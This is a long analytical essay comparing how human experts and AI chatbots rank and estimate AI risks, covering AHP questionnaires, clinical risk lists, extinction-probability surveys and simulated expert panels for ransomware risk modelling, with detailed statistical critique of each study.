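The chatbots were more consistent than the academics on average, with a mean consistency ratio of 0.061 against 0.093. ChatGPT scored 0.035, DedaAI 0.041 and Perplexity 0.044, and only Gemini, at 0.123, exceeded the standard limit of 0.10. Of the 38 academics, 14 exceeded it, two of them with ratios of about 0.26. Srđević included these 14 in his group weights. He had excluded six other people who were also over the limit, so 20 of the 44 who replied exceeded it.

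The instructions may have contributed. According to the article, one example used 5 for a challenge that was "strongly" more important than another, and the next used 1/7 for "strongly" in the opposite direction, although 7 means "very strongly" on Saaty's scale. The academics also made 15 comparisons by email, in a Word document, with nobody to explain the task.

Experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that going through AHP can make a model's answers worse, so we can't conclude that the chatbots judged the challenges better. They gave four small models legal questions with known answers, first with ordinary prompts and then with instructions to go through every step of AHP. GPT-4o-mini improved from 73% correct to 78%, but the other three did worse, and Llama 3 fell from 68% to 53%. The task was harder than Srđević's, because the models had to invent the criteria and calculate the weights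 as well as make the comparisons. Even so, a chatbot that fills in a matrix may rank the challenges differently than it would if someone simply asked for its top six.

### What the two groups ranked highest

The consulting firm OwnYourAI lists the pooled weights for both groups in its summary of *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*, and these weights match every subtotal in the original article.

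| Challenge, in the order listed | Academics: weight | Academics: rank | Chatbots: weight | Chatbots: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 0.259 | 1 | 0.445 | 1 |
| Economic disruption | 0.166 | 4 | 0.225 | 2 |
| Ethical and moral considerations | 0.226 | 2 | 0.110 | 3 |
| Resource and infrastructure limitations | 0.085 | 6 | 0.101 | 4 |
| Social and cultural resistance | 0.093 | 5 | 0.069 | 5 |
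| Regulation and governance | 0.171 | 3 | 0.050 | 6 |

Both groups ranked privacy first. The academics put it slightly ahead of ethics, while the chatbots gave it almost twice the weight of their second choice. The academics gave 48.5% of the total weight to their top two challenges, and the chatbots gave 67% to theirs.

That contrast does not show that individual academics saw the challenges as more equal in importance than the chatbots did, because some of the evenness could come from pooling 38 people with different favourites. Srđević also publishes a measure of how far respondents were from their group's weights, which averages 0.04 for the academics and 0.037 for the chatbots. By his formula, which adds up a respondent's differences on all six challenges, the academic who called everything equal would score about 0.31. For the average to be 0.04, almost all the others would have had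 to match the group nearly exactly. The published figures may instead be averages per challenge, in which case the academics and the chatbots were about equally spread out. Either way, the figures give little support to the idea that chatbots agree with one another more than people do.

The academics gave ethics 1.4 times as much weight as economic disruption, while the chatbots gave economic disruption twice as much weight as ethics. The two groups' weights for economic disruption were fairly close, at 0.166 for the academics and 0.225 for the chatbots, partly because the chatbots gave so much of their total to privacy. Among the other five challenges, economic disruption received 41% of the chatbots' weight and 22% of the academics', and ethics received 20% of the chatbots' and 30% of the academics'.

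The groups were even further apart on regulation and governance. The academics ranked it third and gave it 3.4 times as much weight as the chatbots, which ranked it last. Srđević considers this difference significant and argues that rules for AI must account for systems that set priorities differently from people. He also recommends human oversight and combining chatbots' assessments with human judgement. The answers of four chatbots to one questionnaire are weak support for these two recommendations, though there may be other good reasons for them.

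The abstract of *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* reports a second point of agreement, that both groups ranked social and cultural resistance last, but the results show that both ranked it fifth. The academics ranked limited resources last, and the chatbots ranked governance last. Anyone who read only the abstract would think that people and chatbots agreed on both ends of the list, and would miss the chatbots' low ranking of governance.

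### How closely the rankings agree

Two common rank correlations are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. To calculate rho, take the difference between the two ranks of each item, square the differences and add them up. With *n* items and a total of *D*, the formula is:

rho = 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here the differences in rank are 0 for privacy, 2 for economic disruption, 1 for ethics, 2 for resources, 0 for cultural resistance and 3 for governance. Their squares add up to 18, so rho is 1 − 108/210, or about 0.49.

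Tau is instead based on pairs, and six challenges form 15 pairs. The academics and chatbots put 10 of these in the same order and 5, including the pair of jobs and ethics, in opposite orders. Tau is the difference between the two counts divided by the number of pairs, (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33.

Both numbers suggest moderate agreement, but neither can be distinguished from chance. Six items can be ranked in 720 orders. If one order were picked at random, rho would be at least 0.49 from zero about 36% of the time, and tau at least 0.33 from zero about 47% of the time. Researchers conventionally want that figure to be below 5%. With a list this short, only near-perfect agreement would meet that standard: rho would have to reach about 0.89, which allows at most two separate swaps between neighbours in the ranking. The result is therefore compatible with no real agreement and also with quite a lot.

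Small changes in the weights would also change rho substantially. The academics gave governance 0.171 and economic disruption 0.166, so a few different answers could have reversed their order. Rho would then have been 0.71. The chatbots' weights for ethics and limited resources were also close, at 0.110 and 0.101. Swapping only those two would have made rho 0.26.

Nearly all the measured agreement between the academics and the chatbots comes from privacy. Without it, rho for the remaining five challenges is 0.10, and tau is zero because the two groups agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on the other five. Privacy's first place is probably the most solid result in the study, at least for the chatbots, who gave it far more weight than any other challenge. That result still depends on the list, which combined data protection and security in one broad item and listed it first.

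The chatbots' final ranking of the six challenges is identical to the order in which the questionnaire listed them. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching that order. The layout of the matrix could have produced the match. Respondents filled in only the cells above the diagonal, where a whole number above 1 favours the challenge listed earlier, and favouring the later one requires a fraction. A chatbot that wrote mostly whole numbers would tend to reproduce the order of the list, whatever its training data contained about AI risks.

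The match has another possible explanation. Srđević compiled the list partly from ChatGPT's answers, so its order may already have resembled how a chatbot would rank the risks by importance. The chatbots' ranking could then reflect a real tendency, but it would still not be independent of the list. Under either explanation, the correlation of 0.49 between academics and chatbots is also the correlation between academics and the printed list. Economic disruption came just before ethics on that list, so the printed order may partly explain the best-known difference between people and chatbots.

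Repeating the ranking with the challenges in a different order would help distinguish between these explanations and would take little effort. Nobody seems to have done this, with either the original four chatbots or newer ones. The newest direct comparison of people and models, Kauk's study from November 2026, covers the probability of an existential catastrophe and does not include these six challenges. Srđević's ranking therefore describes four chatbots as they were in 2024, and the models behind today's chatbots are far more capable.

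## Letting chatbots write the list: AI risks in lung medicine

When a questionnaire doesn't list the risks, a chatbot can't copy their order, and its answers show which risks it names on its own. In August 2026, two researchers in Italy had five chatbots list the risks of AI in a branch of lung medicine. All five put errors by the AI, or over-reliance on it, in the top two places. Lung specialists in an earlier survey had seemed more worried about losing their skills, but nobody had asked them to rank that risk against others.

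Open lists have their own weakness, because they don't show why a risk is missing. If a risk isn't on a list of ten, the respondent may never have thought of it or may have ranked it eleventh.

### Five chatbots and fifty risks

In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) studied the risks of AI in a field where doctors work inside the chest with instruments such as the bronchoscope, a thin tube with a camera that goes down the airways. AI can help these doctors recognise suspicious tissue and steer an instrument towards it. The researchers gave the same prompt to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, each in a new chat with no memory of earlier conversations. They asked for exactly ten risks in order of overall priority and gave no examples. For each risk, the chatbot also had to give a cause, the people affected, a countermeasure,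 and scores from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood.

Claude Sonnet 5 then drafted the categories, even though it had written one of the five lists. It sorted the 50 statements into 15 narrow groups and eight broad domains. Marchi supervised the sorting, and two human reviewers checked all of it.

| Domain | Statements | Chatbots that named it | Mean impact | Mean likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
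| Accuracy (wrong diagnoses, misguided instruments) | 9 | 5 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Over-reliance on the AI | 6 | 5 | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| Bias, unequal care and poor results in new settings | 8 | 5 | 4.00 | 3.62 |
| Reliability over time | 5 | 4 | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Loss of skill | 5 | 5 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Explainability and accountability | 9 | 5 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 4 | 4 | 4.50 | 2.75 |
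| Mental load and too many alerts | 4 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.75 |

Of the ten risks that the chatbots ranked first or second, six were about accuracy and four were about over-reliance. These two domains contain 15 of the 50 statements, so if each chatbot had ordered its ten risks at random, only about three of the top ten would have come from them. The two domains are hard to separate, however. DeepSeek was the only chatbot to rank over-reliance first, and the harm it described was a missed cancer, which is also a diagnostic error.

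Explainability and accountability cover whether anyone can tell how an AI reached its answer and who is responsible when it is wrong. Every chatbot named this domain, and it has as many statements as accuracy, so a study that only counted mentions would have placed it joint first. But DeepSeek ranked it highest, at fifth, and the other four chatbots ranked it sixth or ninth at best.

On each list, a risk's rank closely followed its impact score multiplied by its likelihood score, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.93 (negative because first place has the lowest number). "Priority" in these answers therefore meant something close to expected harm. This match is little evidence that the scores are right, since a model that writes ranks and scores in one reply can easily make them fit.

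The lists from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok covered all eight domains, but Claude's left out cybersecurity and mental load, and DeepSeek's left out reliability over time. No list had a separate domain for subjects such as patients' consent, the cost of AI equipment, its environmental footprint, or patients' own use of chatbots, although broader domains may partly cover some of them.

The stability of these lists is uncertain. Marchi and Corbetta ran the prompt twice on each chatbot and judged the themes broadly similar, but they kept only one full answer from each and could not calculate how much the rankings changed. They also left web search on, so some risks may have come from pages the chatbots had just looked up. Because the models probably learned from much of the same text, five similar lists are weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

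### Did the specialists rank loss of skill first?

Deskilling is the loss of skills that clinicians already have, because they practise less without AI. The best evidence for it comes from colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose results Marchi and Corbetta summarise, followed doctors whose clinics introduced AI assistance. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the change and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics could explain part of the drop.

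*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) reports a survey about this risk from May 2026, three months before the chatbot study. Of the 150 specialists asked, 118 replied, from ten countries. They rated 12 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statement that deskilling is a priority for research drew the most agreement, at 89%. Of the respondents, 73% were concerned that routine use of AI would erode existing skills, and 83% that it would keep trainees from developing their own.

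All five chatbots also listed deskilling, but its best rank was third, on Gemini's list, and its average best rank was 4.8. Marchi and Corbetta consider this contrast one of their most important findings. They suggest that models trained on published text may underrate dangers that clinicians notice in their own work.

The contrast is much weaker than it looks, because only one of the 12 statements was about research priorities. The others covered matters such as the value of AI, the need for training without it, and minimum numbers of unassisted procedures. Although 89% of the specialists wanted research on deskilling, no statement covered research on diagnostic errors, so we can't tell from this which they wanted more.

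A risk can also need more research without being expected to cause more harm. Doctors may want studies of deskilling because little is known about it, while still believing that wrong diagnoses hurt more patients.

The survey's other answers suggest less disagreement with the chatbots. After reading a definition of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, 81% of the specialists called it clinically relevant. A smaller share, 73%, were concerned about losing skills, but the two statements were worded too differently for the gap to mean much. Only 38% already knew the term "automation bias". An open question might have made over-reliance look less important to specialists than it is, because many of them had no name for it.

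The survey report also treats automation bias as one of three mechanisms that cause deskilling. If the chatbot study had combined over-reliance and deskilling into one domain, that domain would have been in the top two on at least three of the five lists. The chatbots also scored deskilling close to the leading domains. Multiplying mean impact by mean likelihood gives 14.4 for deskilling and 14.9 for accuracy, although the accuracy figure includes some statements from further down the lists.

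Marchi and Corbetta acknowledge that asking people whether they agree with a single statement about a risk is an easier test than comparing that risk with nine others. They still conclude that specialists and chatbots recognise the same risk but give it a different relative priority. They are right that both recognise the risk, but they can't support the claim about priority because the specialists did not rank the risks.

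### Which medical risks people name themselves

Other groups of doctors and patients often mention errors first when they can answer freely. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists most often saw inaccurate diagnosis or unsuitable treatment as the risk of following an AI's advice. In *Applicable Scenarios, Desired Features, and Risks of AI Psychotherapists in Depression Treatment*, participants mentioned wrong diagnoses 165 times, treatment errors 99 times and breaches of privacy 91 times. Lung specialists might well have done the same, which would have put their answers close to the chatbots'.

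A French survey shows how much the question format can affect which risks a single group reports. In *Health Professional Students’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues (2026) asked 388 students to rate seven possible risks. Dependency on AI (90.9%), breaches of confidentiality (87.4%) and long-term loss of skills (84.8%) drew the most agreement. When students described risks in their own words, the most frequent themes included errors, which were not on the list, as well as dependence and damage to the relationship with patients. The comments contained only 32 separate points, and some students may have been adding risks missing from the list.

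Explainability may be a better candidate for a real difference between doctors and chatbots. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 56.5% of Australian dermatologists were concerned to a large or very large extent about not understanding how an AI had reached its result, almost as many as the 59.3% who worried about inaccurate screening or diagnosis. These doctors rated each risk separately and work in another specialty, so this is only weak evidence.

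### Companion chatbots, toys and griefbots

Outside lung medicine, researchers have come closer to giving people and models the same task. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) examined four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that would connect people seeking assisted dying with providers. In an exercise called the Futures Wheel, participants predicted what would happen if the product existed, then what would follow from each answer, and so on for three rounds. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each assigned an attitude from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", did the exercise 30 times for each product. Forty-two specialists and 42 members of the public each did it once, working alone. Of these 84 people, 36 could ask an AI for suggestions.

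The models produced an average of 27 different risks per run for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. Without AI help, the specialists as a group produced 7 to 17 per product, and the public 14 to 20. Length is a poor measure of insight, since a model can easily keep generating text, so the difference in scale is more interesting. Expert raters judged 93% of the models' risks to be systemic, meaning they would affect whole markets or societies. The share was 12% to 43% for the risks that people listed unaided, except for the specialists' risks from the assisted-dying app, where it was 100%. One typical risk from the models was that "judiciary systems worldwide face overload", while a member of the public wrote "People could die". Raters considered the people's risks less original, but more likely and more severe.

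Two features of the design limit what this result can show. Different experts rated the two sets of risks, and the third-round prompt told the models to describe a systemic consequence. The result therefore shows what models write when told to think on a large scale, which may not be what they would mention first.

The models also listed almost no environmental risks, and the chatbots in the lung study had no separate domain for them either. Yet the risk experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues had put environmental harm among the most likely causes of catastrophe once sensible countermeasures were in place. Seven leading specialists reviewed the models' lists for the three less established products and added 19 risks, including electronic waste from discarded toys and the risk that a child might reveal abuse only to the toy.

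Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) directly measured the overlap between people's and models' lists in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*. In eight workshops, 45 people who work with AI listed 244 risks of companion chatbots, with no list to start from. Only 108 of these (44%) matched a risk that models had generated, even though the researchers pooled the output of several set-ups. This looks like far less agreement than in the lung study, where all five chatbots shared five of the eight domains. Much of the gap is probably due to the lung study's broader categories. Two statements about different security failures would count as agreement under "cybersecurity and privacy", but they would not match if compared as individual risks.

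The 44% also measures overlap in only one direction. Zhou and colleagues do not give the share of risks listed by the models that people had also listed, and they had expert ratings only for the risks that people had listed. Their evaluation therefore could not give credit for a good idea that only a model had listed.

Models may have less to add in specialised medicine. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. AI assistance improved the teams' assessments of a companion chatbot, but did little to improve their assessments of a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients. Marchi and Corbetta suspect a similar limit in their own study, where the chatbots probably borrowed from better-documented parts of medicine because little has been published on AI safety in their field.

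### A matched study of lung specialists

To find out whether specialists and chatbots really disagree about deskilling, researchers could give the specialists the same prompt as the chatbots, asking for ten risks in order of priority, without showing them examples or letting them consult an AI. They would run each model many times and either switch off web search or record its use. People who did not know where each statement came from would then sort the statements into one set of categories. Finally, the specialists and chatbots would rank the combined risks, once by expected harm and once by the need for research, with the risks printed in a different order each time.

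To test agreement, the specialists would have to write their lists before seeing anyone else's. Zhou and colleagues gave 11 teams of young chatbot users a set of risks to start from, and teams given models' risks went on to list an average of 21.1, against 15.6 for teams given practitioners' risks. Marchi and Corbetta propose a Delphi study of specialists that begins with the chatbots' eight domains, which could help the profession set priorities but would be a poor test of agreement.

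## Asking for numbers: extinction and AI-aided cybercrime

To compare how large people and models think a risk is, researchers have to ask for numbers. Kauk asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparable, and compared their answers with those of AI researchers. Other teams have told models to play cybersecurity experts and compared their estimates with those of real experts. People and models gave fairly similar typical answers when asked for a probability, but not always when asked for a count or a sum of money. The models' answers usually varied much less than people's.

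### The same question for researchers and models

In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. The team asked a random part of the sample how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and serious loss of humanity's power, and 1,321 people answered.

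On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the same question, word for word, to general-purpose models from 33 developers, leaving out specialised models such as those for coding or translation. He used OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Each model had to give its best estimate, a range it was 90% confident in, the most likely cause and a short explanation, without searching the web. Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, so Kauk ran every available setting five times. The 3,330 requests cost about $35 in total.

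| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was five times as large for the researchers as for the models. About one researcher in twenty put the probability at 70% or more, while about one model in twenty put it above 15.8%.

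Part of this contrast arises because each researcher answered once, while each model's figure is the average of five runs, which smooths out chance variation. Based on Kauk's reliability figures, single answers from the models would have had an estimated standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

The 241 models' answers are also not independent, because each developer contributed about seven models on average and related models share much of their training. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the models' position plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training.

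### Why the models fall between the researchers' median and mean

The models' typical answer is twice the researchers' median but well below their mean. Most researchers gave low answers, but a minority gave very high ones, which pull the mean well above the median.

Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the real survey. If five models answer 7%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 14%, their median is 10% and their mean is 10.2%, which are close because no answer is extreme. A tight cluster around 10% will fall between the researchers' median and mean.

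The models gave a higher median estimate of extinction risk than the researchers did, but a lower mean. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent, and by that measure the models rate the risk higher than the researchers do, at least half of whom gave 5% or less.

It is less clear why the models gave 10%. They may be blending the published medians and means, or choosing a round number that sounds neither alarmist nor dismissive. Kauk suggests testing whether models trained without published estimates still give similar figures. This would separate repeated figures from any the models work out, but it would require training new models.

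### How far the human answer depends on the question and the people

The researchers' 5% depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of the extinction question to different random groups and reported the results in a 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
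| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because a catastrophe caused by losing control of advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. Different groups answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a specific route to disaster seems to have made disaster easier to imagine. With the more specific wording, the researchers' median matches the models' 10%.

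Kauk used only the general wording, in one English prompt, so we don't know whether the models' estimates would shift in the same way. Wording can greatly change people's forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by certain years, the answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. When they asked in which year the probability would reach certain levels, the figure was 17 years.

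Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted version of the question to the audience at an event on the subject at Harvard University. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event probably worry about the subject more than most, and they chose from ranges instead of writing a number. The survey also took place more than two years later, after AI had become much more capable. Still, models that give slightly higher estimates than AI researchers would be well below this audience's mean.

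Neither group's answers can be treated as the correct ones when judging the models. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. Kauk's study compares the models' estimates with those of one well-defined group in 2023 and does not measure the models' accuracy.

### What changes a model's estimate

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) to 13.2% at $16. More capable models usually cost more, so capability may explain the difference, but price also reflects a model's size and what its developer chooses to charge.

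Newer models' best guesses were no higher than those of older models, but they were closer together. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later. The newer models also gave higher upper limits for their ranges, allowing for worse outcomes.

Kauk suggests that capable models may now draw partly on knowledge of their own abilities, which would make their estimates better grounded, but he says his results do not show this. Newer models may instead agree because they have learned from more of the same text, including the published estimates, or because developers have trained them in similar ways.

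Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than models from American developers, a difference that would raise an estimate of 10% to about 12%. The difference was statistically significant when Kauk compared only these two groups, but not in a joint test that included models from other countries, so it is weak evidence that models' views vary by region. Kauk found no detectable difference between models with downloadable weights and other models.

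Longer reasoning hardly changed the best estimate either. It mainly widened the range, with an upper limit 2.7 percentage points higher at the longest setting than at medium. If the models had been giving a number without reasoning, and more reasoning led to a better answer, the estimate would probably have moved. It may have changed little because the extra reasoning produced arguments on both sides, or because the models returned to a figure they had learned.

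### Loss of control as the cause

The models agreed even more closely on how a catastrophe would happen. Kauk offered them four causes, and at default settings they chose loss of control over AI in an average of 88% of their answers, a competitive race among companies or states in 10%, accidents and poor safety in organisations in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

Kauk's prompt listed the options in a new random order each time, unlike Srđević's questionnaire for academics and chatbots. The order of the options therefore cannot explain the result, but the wording might. The question was about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the prompt described loss of control as the difficulty of controlling agents "far more intelligent than humans", which already suggests people losing their power for good. A terrorist with an AI-designed germ could kill millions without causing extinction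 or permanent disempowerment.

The low figure for malicious use therefore does not contradict the AI researchers who named it more often than any other worry, or the MIT Delphi panel, whose most common top concern was weapons and cyberattacks. Both groups were thinking about harm of any size. Kauk compared the models' answers with human ones only on probabilities, so we can't tell from his study whether the researchers would have blamed loss of control as often as the models did.

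### How repeatable the answers are

Kauk measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between respondents rather than chance differences between runs. Each combination of a model and a reasoning setting counted as a respondent. For a single run, the correlation was 0.54, so nearly half of the variation came from chance. A researcher who asked each model only once could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

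Averaging several runs cancels much of the chance variation. If one run has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* runs has a reliability of:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With five runs and a single-run reliability of 0.54, the reliability of the average is 2.70 / 3.16, or 0.85. That is high enough to compare groups of models, but small differences between two individual models still mean little.

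All five runs named the same cause in 72% of combinations of model and setting. If each answer had independently had an 88% chance of naming loss of control, all five would have named it only 53% of the time. Some models therefore had a stable tendency of their own, even though most models most often named the same cause.

### Putting a number on a ransomware gang

Cybercrime is a better subject than extinction for comparing human and model judgements in detail, because it has a long record and specialists can break an attack into steps and estimate each one. Extinction is a single event with no past cases to learn from.

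*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes such a comparison for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In the scenario, gangs of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies through flaws in software that is open to the internet. They copy the victim's data before locking it, so that they can also threaten to publish it. Expected yearly damage is the product of four factors:

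damage per year = number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

A gang has to get through every step, from entering the network to obtaining payment, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each step. The experts had to estimate ten quantities in all.

The team first set a baseline for each quantity without useful AI, using crime data, case studies and expert review. It then asked how the quantity would change if the gang had AI of a certain ability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define this ability by the hardest task in a set of computer security tests that the AI can solve more than nine times out of ten. They assume that the AI can also solve every easier task and usually fails at harder ones.

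In the first step of an attack, for example, the gang tries to enter the company's network. Its baseline chance of success, without useful AI, was 60%. The experts received descriptions of five real software flaws, ranked from easiest to hardest. For each flaw, they estimated the gang's chance of entry with an AI that could find flaws up to that level of difficulty but no harder ones. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

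The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They made their estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then revised them. They broadly agreed that AI limited to the easier tasks would hardly help an attacker enter a network. An AI that could handle the harder tasks might raise the chance of success to nearly 100%, because attackers often get in by finding the kind of flaw those tasks involve.

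Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five members of the simulated panel, each with a different profile. One was a network defender with ten years' experience and conservative views about what attackers can do, and another was a former intelligence analyst. Murray and colleagues describe how an earlier Claude model helped to write such profiles. For each estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed what solving the test task would require, set a plausible range, checked whether it was too confident, and considered whether the result made sense in practice. The team then averaged the five estimates. It ran only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the results.

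On network entry, the simulated experts gave more weight to what AI could not change. They pointed out that gangs with a 60% success rate were already competent, that AI still made mistakes, and that real company networks differ from tests. They also thought advanced AI would bring real benefits, but disagreed about their size.

### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

On average, the simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's, and none was more than 15% away. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of the estimate or percentage points, but the difference is modest for probabilities of this size. If the human estimate is 60%, a 6% gap is either 3.6 or 6 percentage points.

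This is less impressive than it sounds, because both panels knew the baselines. The baseline for entering a network was 60%, so anyone who expected AI to help the gang do so had to answer between 60% and 100%. An estimator that always answered 80% would be within 20 points of any such answer. The baselines for three later steps were 65%, 70% and 80%, which left even less room for disagreement.

The panels often diverged on quantities without an upper limit, which are a harder test. The simulated experts' estimates for factors such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Such gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If one panel's figures for gangs, attempts and damage are each half of another's, its estimate of total damage is one-eighth as large. The human experts expected AI to increase total damage much more than the simulated ones did, in some cases by a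 factor of more than ten. Panels can therefore agree closely on most probabilities and still disagree about the size of the risk.

The simulated estimates also did not always rise with the AI's ability. An AI that can solve a hard task is assumed to be able to solve the easier ones too, so it should never be less useful to the gang. Yet for some factors the model gave a lower estimate for the harder task. The particular task may have influenced the model too much, for example because it looked less relevant to the step in question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also suggests that the ranking of the tasks may be wrong, or that the human experts, who saw all the tasks at once, may have felt that their answers ought to rise.

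People made mistakes too. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. The human estimates are an uncertain standard, because the panel had only nine people and the comparison covers only one of the study's nine attack scenarios.

### Testing simulated experts on known answers

Nobody knows how many ransomware gangs a future AI would create, so agreement between two panels can't show that either is right. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) therefore began *Scalable Delphi* with numbers they could check. They collected the success rates of AI systems on three sets of computer security tests, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. (Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study.)

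The two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, did well. Their estimates correlated with the true success rates at between 0.91 and 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for always guessing the average of the other systems.

When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the systems and tests, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three sets, so the panels had been using what they knew about the systems. Memory of the published scores was not enough by itself, since the models were wrong by 13.4 and 18.9 points on average when asked to recall the results of one set without seeing the other scores. Those errors were about three to four times as large as in the main test.

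The task is like estimating one student's missing exam mark when you know the other marks and something about every student. This takes skill, but estimating how criminals would use a future AI requires going far beyond the available data. There is a hint of this problem in one set of tests, where the largest error came when the hidden system had done better than all the systems the panel could see.

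### The same ransomware questions for two other models

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, using two rounds as the human panel had. The new panels' probability estimates were again close to those of the human panel. The table shows the median estimates for two quantities with no upper limit, assuming an AI that could solve the hardest of the five tasks.

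| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives a rough total of 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and about 157,000 for Claude Opus 4.1. The original study suggested that simulated experts resemble the more cautious human ones. This fits GPT-5.1's estimates but not Claude Opus 4.1's, so the resemblance seems to depend on the model.

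The written reasons did not explain the gap. On their own, they would have suggested that the two panels agreed. Both models mentioned the same obstacles, including police action and the limited room for new criminals in the ransomware business, but they differed on how much AI would overcome these obstacles.

Another apparent disagreement turned out to be a misunderstanding. The experts were estimating the average ransom. According to their information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the ransom is about $550,000 when they do. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average across all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified which figure they wanted, every simulated expert's answer at the lowest level of AI ability was within 6% of $550,000.

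Multiplying by 30% makes a figure 70% lower, which matches the largest gap in the original study. The match may be a coincidence, because that study used a different model and different prompts. Even so, an ambiguous question can produce a difference as large as the ones researchers attribute to opinion.

To see whether the method works outside cybersecurity, Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For strong warming by 2050, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120, so the models' agreement with each other did not mean they agreed with people.

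### Reservations about simulated experts

Simulated panels are attractive mainly because they save time and money. Murray and colleagues say that one attack scenario can take specialists in both AI and cybercrime up to a month of part-time work. Lorenz and Fritz's repetition with language models took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

Twenty-two specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance had a mixed response to the idea at a workshop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants worried that the method was new and had little evidence to support it. There was also strong interest in finding out whether it could replace or supplement human experts, because so few people know both AI and cybersecurity. Several people who wrote the paper had helped develop the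 method for the ransomware study, so these reservations do not come only from its opponents.

The models' estimates depend on their training data. A model will know more about risks that people have often written about, and anyone who can influence the data could influence the estimates. Agreement with published experts is also weaker evidence if the model has learned from their publications. The ransomware comparison has less of this problem than Kauk's study, because its human estimates came out after the training data for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended.

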